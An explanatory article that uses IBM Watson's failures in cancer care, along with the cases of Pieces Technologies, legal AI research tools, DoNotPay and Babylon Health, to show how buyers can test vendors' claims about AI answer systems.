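# What IBM Watson's failures in medicine teach about judging claims for AI answer systems

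## What Watson was and how it entered medicine

Watson was a question-answering system, which took a question in ordinary language and returned an answer instead of a search engine's list of documents. IBM built it to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions. IBM then spent most of a decade adapting the technology for hospitals. The best-known result was Watson for Oncology, software for advising on cancer treatment, which IBM had discontinued by 2021.

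Anyone choosing a medical AI system today must judge whether it can do what its maker claims, as the hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology had to. Those hospitals had little evidence. Three years after IBM began selling the product, the company had run no clinical trial of it and had not opened it to critical review by outside scientists, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished a September 2017 investigation by the medical news outlet STAT. IBM did have a famous victory in a quiz. How strongly that victory supported claims about medicine depends on what the quiz machine did.

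### How the quiz system worked

*Jeopardy!* players have to name the thing that a short statement describes. They lose money for wrong answers, so a good player also has to know when not to answer. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a champion-level machine would have to answer about 70 percent of the clues, get more than 80 percent of those right, and take no more than three seconds on each. Their design, DeepQA, used a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and had no access to the web during play.

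The software first analysed the question. It parsed the clue and looked for the word that names the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. About 12 percent of clues contain no such word, so the software had to infer the type from context. It also split compound clues into parts. The answer to one clue was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the system had to find all four before choosing among them.

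Next, Watson ran several kinds of search over the library to generate a few hundred candidate answers, most of them wrong. IBM's engineers wanted many candidates at this stage because later steps could not recover an answer that the searches had missed. For about 85 percent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A filter that needed little computation then reduced the candidates to roughly 100.

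In the third and most demanding step, the system gathered evidence for each surviving candidate and scored it. It searched again for passages containing both the candidate and the terms of the clue, and more than 50 separate scoring programs rated the results. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and a retrieved passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally, while one that compares grammatical structure puts Nixon ahead because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates or geography. One ruled out Thoreau as the answer to a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594 because he was born more than two centuries later.

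Finally, Watson ranked the answers. It merged different names for the same answer ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe"), then combined all the scores using a statistical model that IBM had fitted to past questions with known answers. This produced an ordered list in which each answer had a confidence, an estimate of the probability that it was correct. Watson did not buzz if the top answer's confidence fell below a threshold. For the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because the news had often covered a border dispute between the two. Argentina ranked first once the model included scores for geography and the reliability of the sources.

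Much of the system's success depended on using that confidence figure to choose which questions to answer. Suppose a system would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could answer only the 50 questions it rated highest and get 40 of them right, or 80 percent. If the scores were worthless, its accuracy would stay at 40 percent however few questions it answered. IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, was right on 47 percent of the few clues it rated most highly and on 13 percent overall. By 2010 DeepQA was answering 70 percent of clues and getting about 85 percent of those right. Past champions had been right 85 to 95 percent of the time, on the 40 to 50 percent of clues where they beat their rivals to the buzzer.

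IBM properly validated Watson for the quiz by measuring its progress on blind test sets of more than 2,000 questions. Validation means testing whether a system does its stated task on cases it was not built from.

The 2010 paper's most relevant result for medicine has received much less attention than the quiz scores. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried DeepQA on questions from TREC, a research evaluation for text search and question answering. These were also factual questions, but more simply worded than the quiz clues. DeepQA's accuracy was then above 50 percent on *Jeopardy!* but only about 35 percent on TREC. The engineers added components suited to TREC in a matter of weeks, and after they also refitted the ranking model to TREC questions, accuracy passed 60 percent. This gave IBM some reason to think the design could be adapted to a new field quickly. But the test also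 showed that accuracy could be much lower without adaptation, and the adaptation required a stock of questions with known answers.

Published sources do not always contain the right answer in cancer treatment. *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2015) describes lung cancer specialists whose decisions IBM wanted to model. For some of these decisions, no journal article or clinical guideline yet held the right answer, and the developers had to learn it by watching the doctors practise. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, who led the quiz project, warned colleagues in 2011 that Watson was not an all-purpose answer machine. The warning did not fit the marketing, and he left the following year.

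The language models behind today's chatbots work differently from Watson. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer word by word, computing at each point which words are likely to come next. It does not need to list candidates or run separate scorers on them, and the sentences it writes may not appear in any document. Many products now have the model search documents first and cite them, which restores part of Watson's second and third steps, but the model still composes the reply. Watson answered a clue with a name or short phrase and a probability that IBM had fitted against known answers. A language model can return several fluent paragraphs in which one sentence is right and the next is wrong, and readers cannot tell from the fluency which sentences are right. It is also far more flexible, since the same model can summarise a patient's history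 and answer an exam question, whereas IBM had to rebuild Watson for each new job.

### The products that carried the name

Because of that rebuilding, "Watson" in a headline can mean several different things. Eric Brown, IBM's research director for Watson, described it to IEEE Spectrum as a collection of technologies that the company combined differently for each use. At least four of the resulting medical products come up in discussions of Watson's failure, and people often confuse them.

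Watson for Oncology came out of an agreement between IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In its 2012 announcement, the center promised a "decision support tool" that would help doctors everywhere with individual diagnoses and treatment plans. Clinical decision support software advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. IBM sold the product, and by September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it.

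The Oncology Expert Advisor belonged to a different hospital, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It was meant to be a bedside tool that read a patient's electronic record and the research literature, then recommended treatment. MD Anderson (2013) announced a prototype on October 18, 2013, after a year's work with IBM. *The future of cancer treatment and research* (MD Anderson, 2013), published the next month, describes the hospital's plan to start with leukaemia. MD Anderson shelved the tool after spending $62 million, a figure Lohr takes from a public audit.

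The two Watson projects most often confused are the one at MD Anderson and the adviser trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the confusion matters for anyone using Watson as a precedent. The MD Anderson project cost $62 million and never became a commercial product. The Memorial Sloan Kettering adviser produced the unsafe recommendations that later made news. IBM itself told STAT's reporters that the two efforts were separate.

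Watson for Genomics, which dealt with tumour DNA, grew out of research with the University of North Carolina. Lohr reports that the oncologists there had watched the quiz and expected an answer machine, and that the two sides "talked past each other for about a year". They settled on a task that suited Watson better, linking a patient's mutations to mentions of the same mutations in thousands of papers. The New York Genome Center, another partner, described a version that took variations in a patient's genome and gave the doctor a list of relevant literature to review, with the drugs named in it, which is a more modest task than recommending a treatment. Lohr reports that the system sometimes found options that physicians might have missed.

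IBM also sold a package for matching patients to clinical trials and another for drug research, called Watson for Drug Discovery. The drug research package included a search engine for chemists to search scientific abstracts, according to The Register (2019). Neither package advised doctors on how to treat patients.

### Watson for Oncology in front of a doctor

Jupiter Medical Center in Florida was one of two American hospitals using Watson for Oncology when STAT's reporters visited in 2017. A nurse there, Jean Thompson, spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. After entering them, she clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". Hospitals could avoid some of the typing by linking the product to their electronic records, but the link was expensive and came on top of a fee of $200 to $1,000 per patient.

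The screen then showed treatment options in three colours. Green marked the top recommendation, orange the alternatives, and red the treatments that Watson recommended against. It also showed journal articles and figures such as survival rates. On the morning of the visit, the patient was a 73-year-old with lung cancer, and Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already picked. One of them, Sujal Shah, found the background articles helpful and reassuring but learned nothing new from the system.

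Watson for Oncology worked differently from DeepQA, the quiz system, though both produced a ranked list with evidence attached and a doctor who remembered the quiz could easily have assumed they worked the same way. In DeepQA, the evidence determined the ranking. In Watson for Oncology, Scientific American reports, the recommendation came from what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had taught the system, and a separate literature search supplied the supporting reading, so the reading might not match the recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, described asking about patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and getting a recommendation for a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally kept for cancer that had. The study shown in support was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang had no way to find out why the system had recommended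 the drug.

The product's appeal is easier to understand by looking at the work of a tumour board, or multidisciplinary team, a meeting of cancer specialists who agree on a patient's treatment plan. At Manipal Hospitals in India, the board had 20 physicians, who typically studied their cases for a week and then discussed them for an hour. S.P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, told STAT that five cases went undiscussed for every one the board took up. Software that could give the board's answer in seconds would have been very useful for those other patients, if the answer was right. IBM said that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the system before hospitals began using it. But the same hospital had supplied the system's recommendations, so this was a weaker check than the blind tests IBM had run for the quiz.

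### From the quiz match to the sale

Watson won its match on January 14, 2011, before an audience at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, and the match was broadcast a month later (Ferrucci, 2013). On September 12 of that year, IBM announced that it would develop health applications with the insurer WellPoint, according to eWeek's *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research*. Memorial Sloan Kettering joined in March 2012. IBM and the hospital planned pilots in lung, breast and prostate cancer for late 2012 and wider distribution by late 2013, according to Health Data Management's *Memorial Sloan Onboard to Enhance Watson Supercomputer Technology*.

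Two medical practices, one in Maine and one in New York, signed up in February 2013 as the first outside testers of a Watson cancer product, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology under that name in about 2014, a date inferred from STAT's report that it had been on sale for "three years". In April 2015 IBM gathered its medical business into a division called Watson Health. It then spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical records, billing data and scans, according to Lohr. The largest purchase that Scientific American mentions was the data firm Truven, which IBM bought for $2.6 billion in 2016, gaining access to 100 million patient records.

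Accounts differ on when the MD Anderson project ended. Lohr writes that the hospital abandoned it in 2016 after four years. STAT reports that the hospital cancelled the partnership in February 2017, after more than three years and $60 million. The two accounts roughly agree on the cost. The most likely explanation for the different dates is that work stopped in 2016 and the break became public the following February.

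In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that recorded unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology; KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarises the story. By late April 2019 IBM was reportedly cutting back its drug discovery unit, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020. Lohr adds that IBM "also shelved" Watson for Oncology but gives no separate date. Telehealth and Telecare Aware places both withdrawals in 2020, but it relies on Lohr's article. It is safest to say only that the oncology product was gone by July 2021, when that article appeared.

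On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of what remained of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. IBM did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022) put the value at more than $1 billion, citing people familiar with the plans. That would be roughly a quarter of the $4 billion or more that IBM had paid for acquisitions, though both figures are minimums and the assets sold may not exactly match those bought. Watson Health had annual revenue of about $1 billion and was losing money, according to press reports cited in SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

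IBM sold its Watson Health assets but kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). Many readers took the headlines to mean that IBM had sold Watson itself. The buyer, Francisco Partners, got databases, imaging software and reference products. When the sale closed on June 30, 2022, it put them into a new company named Merative, based in Ann Arbor, Michigan (Francisco Partners, 2022). One of the products is Micromedex, a drug reference for clinicians. Merative now offers it with an AI-powered search for clinical decision support, which the company advertises as "clinically validated".

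## Turning a promotional claim into one that can be tested

Merative calls its drug reference "clinically validated". That may well describe careful work, but a hospital cannot check the claim as worded because it omits the software version, the task, the patients and the result. Many of IBM's statements about Watson had the same gaps, and a few were plainly wrong. Overclaiming means stating or implying more ability than the available evidence supports. To detect it, a buyer has to rewrite the claim until it is clear what result would prove it false.

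### What IBM promised and what the product did

The day after Watson's quiz victory, IBM ran an advertisement saying it was already "exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia. This promised very little, and no test could have refuted it. The company made bolder claims once it had chosen medicine as its market. Lohr reports that Ginni Rometty, then chief executive, called health care IBM's "moon shot" and was "absolutely positive about it". Vuori (2023) writes in the summary of a business school case on IBM that senior managers and the media claimed Watson would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors.

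By 2017 IBM was making claims about a product already on sale, which are easier to check. One of its sales representatives claimed that Watson for Oncology could search masses of data and identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Scientific American reports that the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering taught the system the doctors' treatment preferences and did not use information about which patients had lived or died. Without that information, the system could not discover that an unfamiliar treatment worked better, so the claim was false. A buyer could have rejected it without a trial by asking where the recommendations came from.

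STAT's reporters compared the product to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is closer to the truth than the sales pitch, though it is a little unfair, since no doctor sat behind the screen answering each case.

Doctors outside the United States had complained that the advice favoured American practice. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, made a different mistake when reporters asked her whether relying on one hospital created bias. "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," she replied, meaning patient cases and millions of articles. The articles could not have removed the bias, because they supplied only the supporting reading for the advice. IBM later claimed that she had been talking about Watson in general. Perhaps she was, given how many products shared the name, but the correction left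 the question about the cancer product unanswered.

IBM also made claims that anyone could check by counting. *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) reports that in June 2017 a spokeswoman said Watson had learned six types of cancer and would add eight more that year, for a total of 14. By September the product covered seven, and executives were promising 12 by the end of the year.

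Buyers read their own meanings into the vaguer claims. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, K. Adam Lee, who directed chest cancer care, said staff told patients Watson was like another consultation, "but it's a worldwide consultation". A nurse, Kerri Ward, agreed, citing 300 journals, textbooks and databases and adding that Sloan Kettering supplied the clinical information. Most of her facts were right, but they did not make Watson a worldwide consultation. Robert Garrett, who ran a hospital group in New Jersey, went further and credited the product with knowledge of patient outcomes that it did not have. He understood the database to show how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

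IBM openly celebrated Memorial Sloan Kettering in press releases as Watson's only trainer. A buyer can evidently read true statements about a product and still believe something false, which is a good reason to ask the staff who use a system what they tell patients about it.

### Warnings and pressures inside IBM

Some people at IBM were more cautious about Watson. David Ferrucci warned in 2011 that it was no all-purpose answer machine, but this had little effect. He also told colleagues that it might fail a reading comprehension test for seven-year-olds. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with narrow "credibility demonstrations", such as predicting whether a particular person would react badly to a particular drug. He told Lohr, "I was told I didn't understand."

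Kohn's proposal would have given IBM a claim it could test, because doctors can compare a prediction about a drug reaction with what happens to the patient. It would also have been much harder to sell as a moon shot. After the quiz show, customers clamoured for their own Watson, but IBM had little to offer them. Current and former insiders told Lohr that executives from services and sales dominated top management, and that product specialists might have seen how closely the engineers had tailored the machine to a quiz show.

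IBM also badly needed a success. By September 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. It employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division and expected health care to be a $200 billion market. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that the company had "turned the marketing engine loose" without controlling how it built the product.

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author on medical AI, suggested that IBM had little to gain from running the missing trials. Regulators did not require one and hospitals were already buying, so a trial could do little for sales, while a mediocre result would have been very bad for IBM. Choi was guessing at the company's motives from outside, and several of Lohr's sources were former employees looking back on a failure. Still, the incentive is real enough, since a seller has little reason to produce evidence when hospitals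 buy without it.

IBM did not accept that it had acted improperly. It told STAT that it had worked with researchers and presented data at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals. It also said hospitals could adapt the product to local practice, and executives said the product was saving doctors time. Rob Thomas, who later ran the Watson business, described the setbacks as part of commercialising a new technology.

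Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, defended Watson by arguing that doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports, and that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. He called bringing the best information to a medical decision a "no-brainer". The parachute comparison works when the benefit is enormous and the alternative is almost certain death. But when an oncologist chooses between two established chemotherapy regimens, the difference between them may be modest and may favour either one, so intuition is a poor guide to whether the software has helped.

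### What a testable claim contains

A claim about a medical answer system is testable when it specifies the system and its version, the task, the patients, the comparison and the outcome.

The version matters because both medicine and software change. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within one week, after a single conference presentation. Watson "doesn't turn around on a dime like that", he said. A good test result from the month before would have been of little use to a lung cancer specialist. Test results for a language model product can also go out of date, because its maker can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

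A testable claim needs to describe the task with a more exact verb than "help" or "support". Saying that Watson "supported" Sujal Shah's decision at Jupiter would have been true of the articles it showed him but misleading about its recommendation. The claim also needs to specify the patients, because a result from New York may not apply even in a country that follows American guidelines. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said that Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, and that his oncologists would have to adjust Watson's advice.

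Sellers most often leave out the comparison. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital employed no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Generalists there might have treated patients better with Watson than without it, even if the product added nothing for specialists in Florida. IBM's best case for the product was probably in hospitals like this one, and a trial there would have been very informative. Finally, the outcome has to be something people can count, with a rule for counting it and a date by which to count it.

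Take the statement by IBM executives that Watson for Oncology was ensuring that patients got "top-quality care". A testable version might read:

> In hospitals without a cancer specialist, doctors use the September 2017 version of Watson for Oncology to choose drug treatment for adults with newly diagnosed colon cancer. Their patients are more likely to be alive after three years than the patients of similar doctors who work without it.

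IBM never made that claim and had no evidence for it. But someone could have tested it by running the comparison, which wasn't possible with "top-quality care".

### Five levels of evidence

Evidence for a claim like this comes in several kinds, and sellers often present one kind as if it were another. In order of closeness to what happens to a patient, they are:

1. Exam scores. The system answers set questions whose answers the examiners already know.
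2. Agreement with experts. Researchers measure concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches that of doctors.
3. Rates of dangerous error. Reviewers count severe errors, meaning answers that could cause death or serious injury if someone followed them, including answers that leave out a necessary step.
4. Results with real users. Clinicians or patients work with the system, and researchers measure what those people then decide or do.
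5. Patient outcomes. Researchers compare survival, complications or quality of life between patients whose care involved the system and similar patients whose care did not.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a product agrees with specialists in 96 percent of cases. Its answers in the other 4 percent could all be reasonable alternatives, or they could include a drug that would kill the patient. The concordance figure would be the same either way. A product that makes few severe errors can still do harm if tired doctors misread its answers.

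The evidence for a product has to match the claim made about it. A hospital that wants a faster way to find articles doesn't need evidence about survival and can reasonably settle for a test of whether its doctors find the right ones. But "top-quality care" is a claim about patients, so it needs evidence about patient outcomes.

The evidence for Watson for Oncology's advice showed only how often it agreed with experts. When STAT investigated in 2017, the only studies of the product were conference abstracts, although IBM had mentioned peer-reviewed journals. Most of them measured concordance, the rate at which Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices. In all but one, a paying customer had run the study, IBM staff were among the authors, or both. Some abstracts also reported that the product saved doctors time in actual use, but this did not show whether its advice was good. IBM had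 published no rate of dangerous errors, and its internal 2017 slides recording unsafe recommendations did not become public until 2018. The evidence could support a claim such as "at this hospital, Watson's recommendation for these patients matched our doctors' choice in X percent of cases". Some hospitals might have paid for a product with that claim, though it is much narrower than a "moon shot".

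Studies with real users are more common now, at least for modest tasks. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of software that drafts hospital discharge summaries. Across 384 discharges, physicians used the AI's text in their final note 57 percent of the time, and missing details remained the main concern. A hospital can learn something from these results about how its own doctors might use such a tool, but nothing about treatment advice.

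### Pieces Technologies and the missing denominator

An exact number can be as hard to test as a slogan. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' care. It advertised the software's rate of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. In September 2024 the company settled with the Texas attorney general, whose investigation had found the advertised rates "likely inaccurate".

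The figures are confusing even if they are accurate. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a hallucination rate of "<.001" and, in the same release, a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent. Both figures equal one error in 1,000. By the time of the settlement, the company was advertising a "critical" rate below 0.001 percent and a "severe" rate below one in 100,000, Healthcare Dive reports. These two figures are also equal, and are a hundred times lower than those from 2023. The software may have improved, or the company may have changed its definition or its way of counting. A hospital could not tell which from the advertisement.

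The claim of one in 100,000, as the attorney general quoted it, has no unit. The 2023 release suggests that the unit is summaries, because in it the chief executive spoke of aiming for less than one error per million summaries. But a hospital patient gets many summaries. The company had written about a million for some 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. At one error per 1,000 summaries, up to 1,000 summaries could have been faulty. If each concerned a different patient, about 1.4 percent of patients would have had one. The same performance could therefore be reported as 0.1 percent of summaries with an error or 1.4 percent of patients.

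Pieces compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10 percent of patients' medical records. This comparison again mixes units, since a whole record contains far more text than one summary. A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions, and a summary can leave out a drug allergy without containing a false sentence.

The method of counting may also understate the error rate. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picks summaries at random, has a second AI compare them with the medical record, and has a physician review those the AI flags. If physicians read only flagged summaries, they never see the errors the second AI misses, so the measured rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of errors the AI catches. If a million summaries contained 100 severe errors, and the AI flagged ten that physicians then confirmed, the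 company would report one error in 100,000 when the true rate was one in 10,000. To estimate how many errors the AI misses, physicians would also have to read a random sample of the summaries it passed.

Physicians who found no severe errors would still need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to support the claim of "less than one in 100,000" with 95 percent confidence. When reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* reaches 3.) A buyer who sees a very low error rate should ask how many cases a qualified person read.

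None of this proves that the company's figures were false. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate, and paid no penalty. It also complained that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated, and the public still does not know the true rate.

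The terms of the agreement are more useful to a buyer than the accusation. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must disclose how it defines the measure and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement runs for five years, though the company could ask to end it after one. Any hospital can ask any supplier for the same definition and calculation without waiting for an attorney general to act.

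### Legal research tools and the word "hallucination"

Lawyers faced a similar problem with claims about AI research tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Its rival Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in its Westlaw database. Like many medical products, both companies' tools search a collection of documents before a language model writes the answer. Neither company had published evidence for its claims, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

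The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, first had to define a hallucination. They counted an answer as one if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the tool had written. A narrower definition would require only that each citation link to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case that a different judge had written. That answer would pass under the narrower definition, and so would a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. Watson's advice to Taewoo Kang would have been suspect under the researchers' definition, because the study backing it was of a different kind of patient.

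Next they wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. The set included bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law, and 22 questions built on a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, scored a sample of 48 and agreed with them 85 percent of the time.

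| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The first three columns of figures come from Magesh and colleagues, and dividing those figures gives the last column. Incomplete answers are refusals and answers without citations. As with Pieces, the ranking depends on the denominator. Over all questions, Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI. But it gave a complete answer to fewer than four questions in ten, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination.

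All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so searching legal documents first seems to reduce false answers. But it did not come close to eliminating them, as the makers' advertising had suggested it would. The two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. The researchers designed many questions to find weaknesses, so the percentages do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. They also describe products that are now more than two years old. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test and described its promise more carefully. It said it was not promising perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, which does not assure a buyer that the answers are correct.

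### What advertising law asks of a seller

DoNotPay sold a subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, charged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

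The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product performs like a professional unless it already holds "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. That means tests or studies that draw on the expertise of professionals in the field and that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The rule applies to implied claims as well as stated ones, and the order lists medical services among the professions it covers. The order binds only DoNotPay, but its standard is useful for judging other claims. By that standard, a handful of conference abstracts on concordance would hardly have supported "top-quality care".

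FTC staff also raised concerns about health claims for an app that used AI to detect sexually transmitted infections. Its maker, HeHealth, then withdrew the app and the claims and agreed to refund customers whose orders it had not fulfilled, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny*.

Enforcement has continued under the present administration. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In March 2026 the agency settled with Air AI, which sells customer service software, over promises of business growth and earnings (Law360, *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims*, 2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It alleged that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI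 marketing service called "Active Listening". State attorneys general are also using existing consumer protection, licensing and advertising laws against AI products (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026).

The Air AI and Cox cases did not concern medical accuracy, and a hospital should not assume that a regulator has checked the figure in a brochure. It can ask for the evidence itself. The DoNotPay order requires the company to keep the tests it relied on for each claim, and any test, study or complaint in its possession that contradicts the claim. A hospital can ask a supplier for both kinds of record, and asking for the second might have brought IBM's internal slides to light before a sale.

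## What quiz, exam and benchmark scores show

Testing a system on questions with known answers takes little work, so a score on such a test is often the first evidence a supplier offers. IBM already had a famous score, from the television quiz show Jeopardy!, when it took Watson into medicine.

### From quiz clues to medical clues

At a demonstration in May 2011, Watson received one patient's details a few at a time, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. As the details came in, its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, to Behçet's disease and finally to Lyme disease, with 73 percent confidence. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) described the demonstration and commented that diagnosis "isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question".

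That is roughly true once somebody has done most of the doctor's work. Connecticut is a strong clue, since Lyme disease is named after a town there, but a patient with blurred vision might not mention living near it unless somebody asked. The 73 percent is also hard to interpret. For the quiz, IBM had fitted such figures to past questions with known answers. A doctor could rely on one only if IBM had done the same with patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed.

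*Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) sets out the steps for turning the quiz system into a clinical adviser. IBM's developers practised on Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz that the American College of Physicians runs for trainee doctors, in which players name a disease or finding from a short description. These questions suited the machine because they had the same form as *Jeopardy!* clues. A rising score could show that the system was getting better at processing medical language and sources, but not how it would handle a patient.

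IBM's engineers knew that the form of the question mattered. In *WatsonPaths* (2017), Lally, Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that some important applications do not have "factoid" questions like those in the quiz. Mike Barborak, a co-author, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a patient who hands over hundreds of pages of medical records and asks what is wrong, which he said "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer".

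Written exams for doctors have similar limits. An exam question might describe a 60-year-old smoker with crushing chest pain and ask for the diagnosis. In a clinic, the same patient may say he has indigestion, and the doctor has to think to ask whether the pain spreads to his arm, then decide which tests to order. There may also not be one right answer yet, so a sensible doctor sometimes treats two possible causes at once, or waits a week and re-examines the patient. A multiple-choice question with one correct answer gives no credit for that.

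### Babylon Health's exam result

Babylon Health, a London company, offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked about symptoms and suggested where to seek care. On June 27, 2018, it announced that its AI had taken the diagnostic parts of the exam for membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners, the final test for British trainee GPs. The AI scored 81 percent, compared with an average pass mark of 72 percent over five years. Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors* reported the company's conclusion that its AI could give health advice "on-par with practising clinicians".

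The software used a network of probabilities, not a language model. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network links risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. Babylon took the frequency of each disease from population data where it could, and asked doctors to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom. From a patient's answers, the software computed the most likely diseases and the most informative next question. It then chose one of six actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, based on the probability of each disease and the harm of responding too slowly, with a penalty for excessive caution.

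The exam result rested on 51 practice questions. Fifteen imitated the written paper, and for these Babylon gave the software every fact in the question. The right condition was among its top three suggestions in 13 of them, or 86.7 percent. The other 36 imitated the clinical skills exam, so the software started with the main complaint and got other facts only by asking for them. It met the same top-three standard in 27, or 75 percent. The average of the two percentages is 80.85, which matches the headline score, but counting all 51 questions equally gives 78 percent. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 88 percent, a range that includes the pass mark.

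The 72 percent pass mark was also a poor comparison because successful candidates usually score higher. The GP magazine Pulse nevertheless reported it as the average mark of real doctors. The pass mark also applied to the whole exam, which tests much besides diagnosis, and Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that their result did not show the software could pass the full exam. Martin Marshall, the college's vice chair, called the comparison with candidates "dubious", and the college pointed out that revision questions do not necessarily match the real paper. Mobasher Butt of Babylon replied that the questions had the same format as the exam and that the college itself had set the pass mark, according to MobiHealthNews.

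Within two days of the announcement, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Australia, also pointed out in Coiera (2018), *Paper Review*, that Babylon had accepted a right answer anywhere in the software's top three, while human candidates presumably had to commit to one. In another part of Babylon's study, which used 30 published cases, this difference in scoring changed who did better. The software's first suggestion was right 70 percent of the time and the doctors' 75.3 percent. When any of the top three counted, the software scored 96.7 percent and the doctors 90.3 percent.

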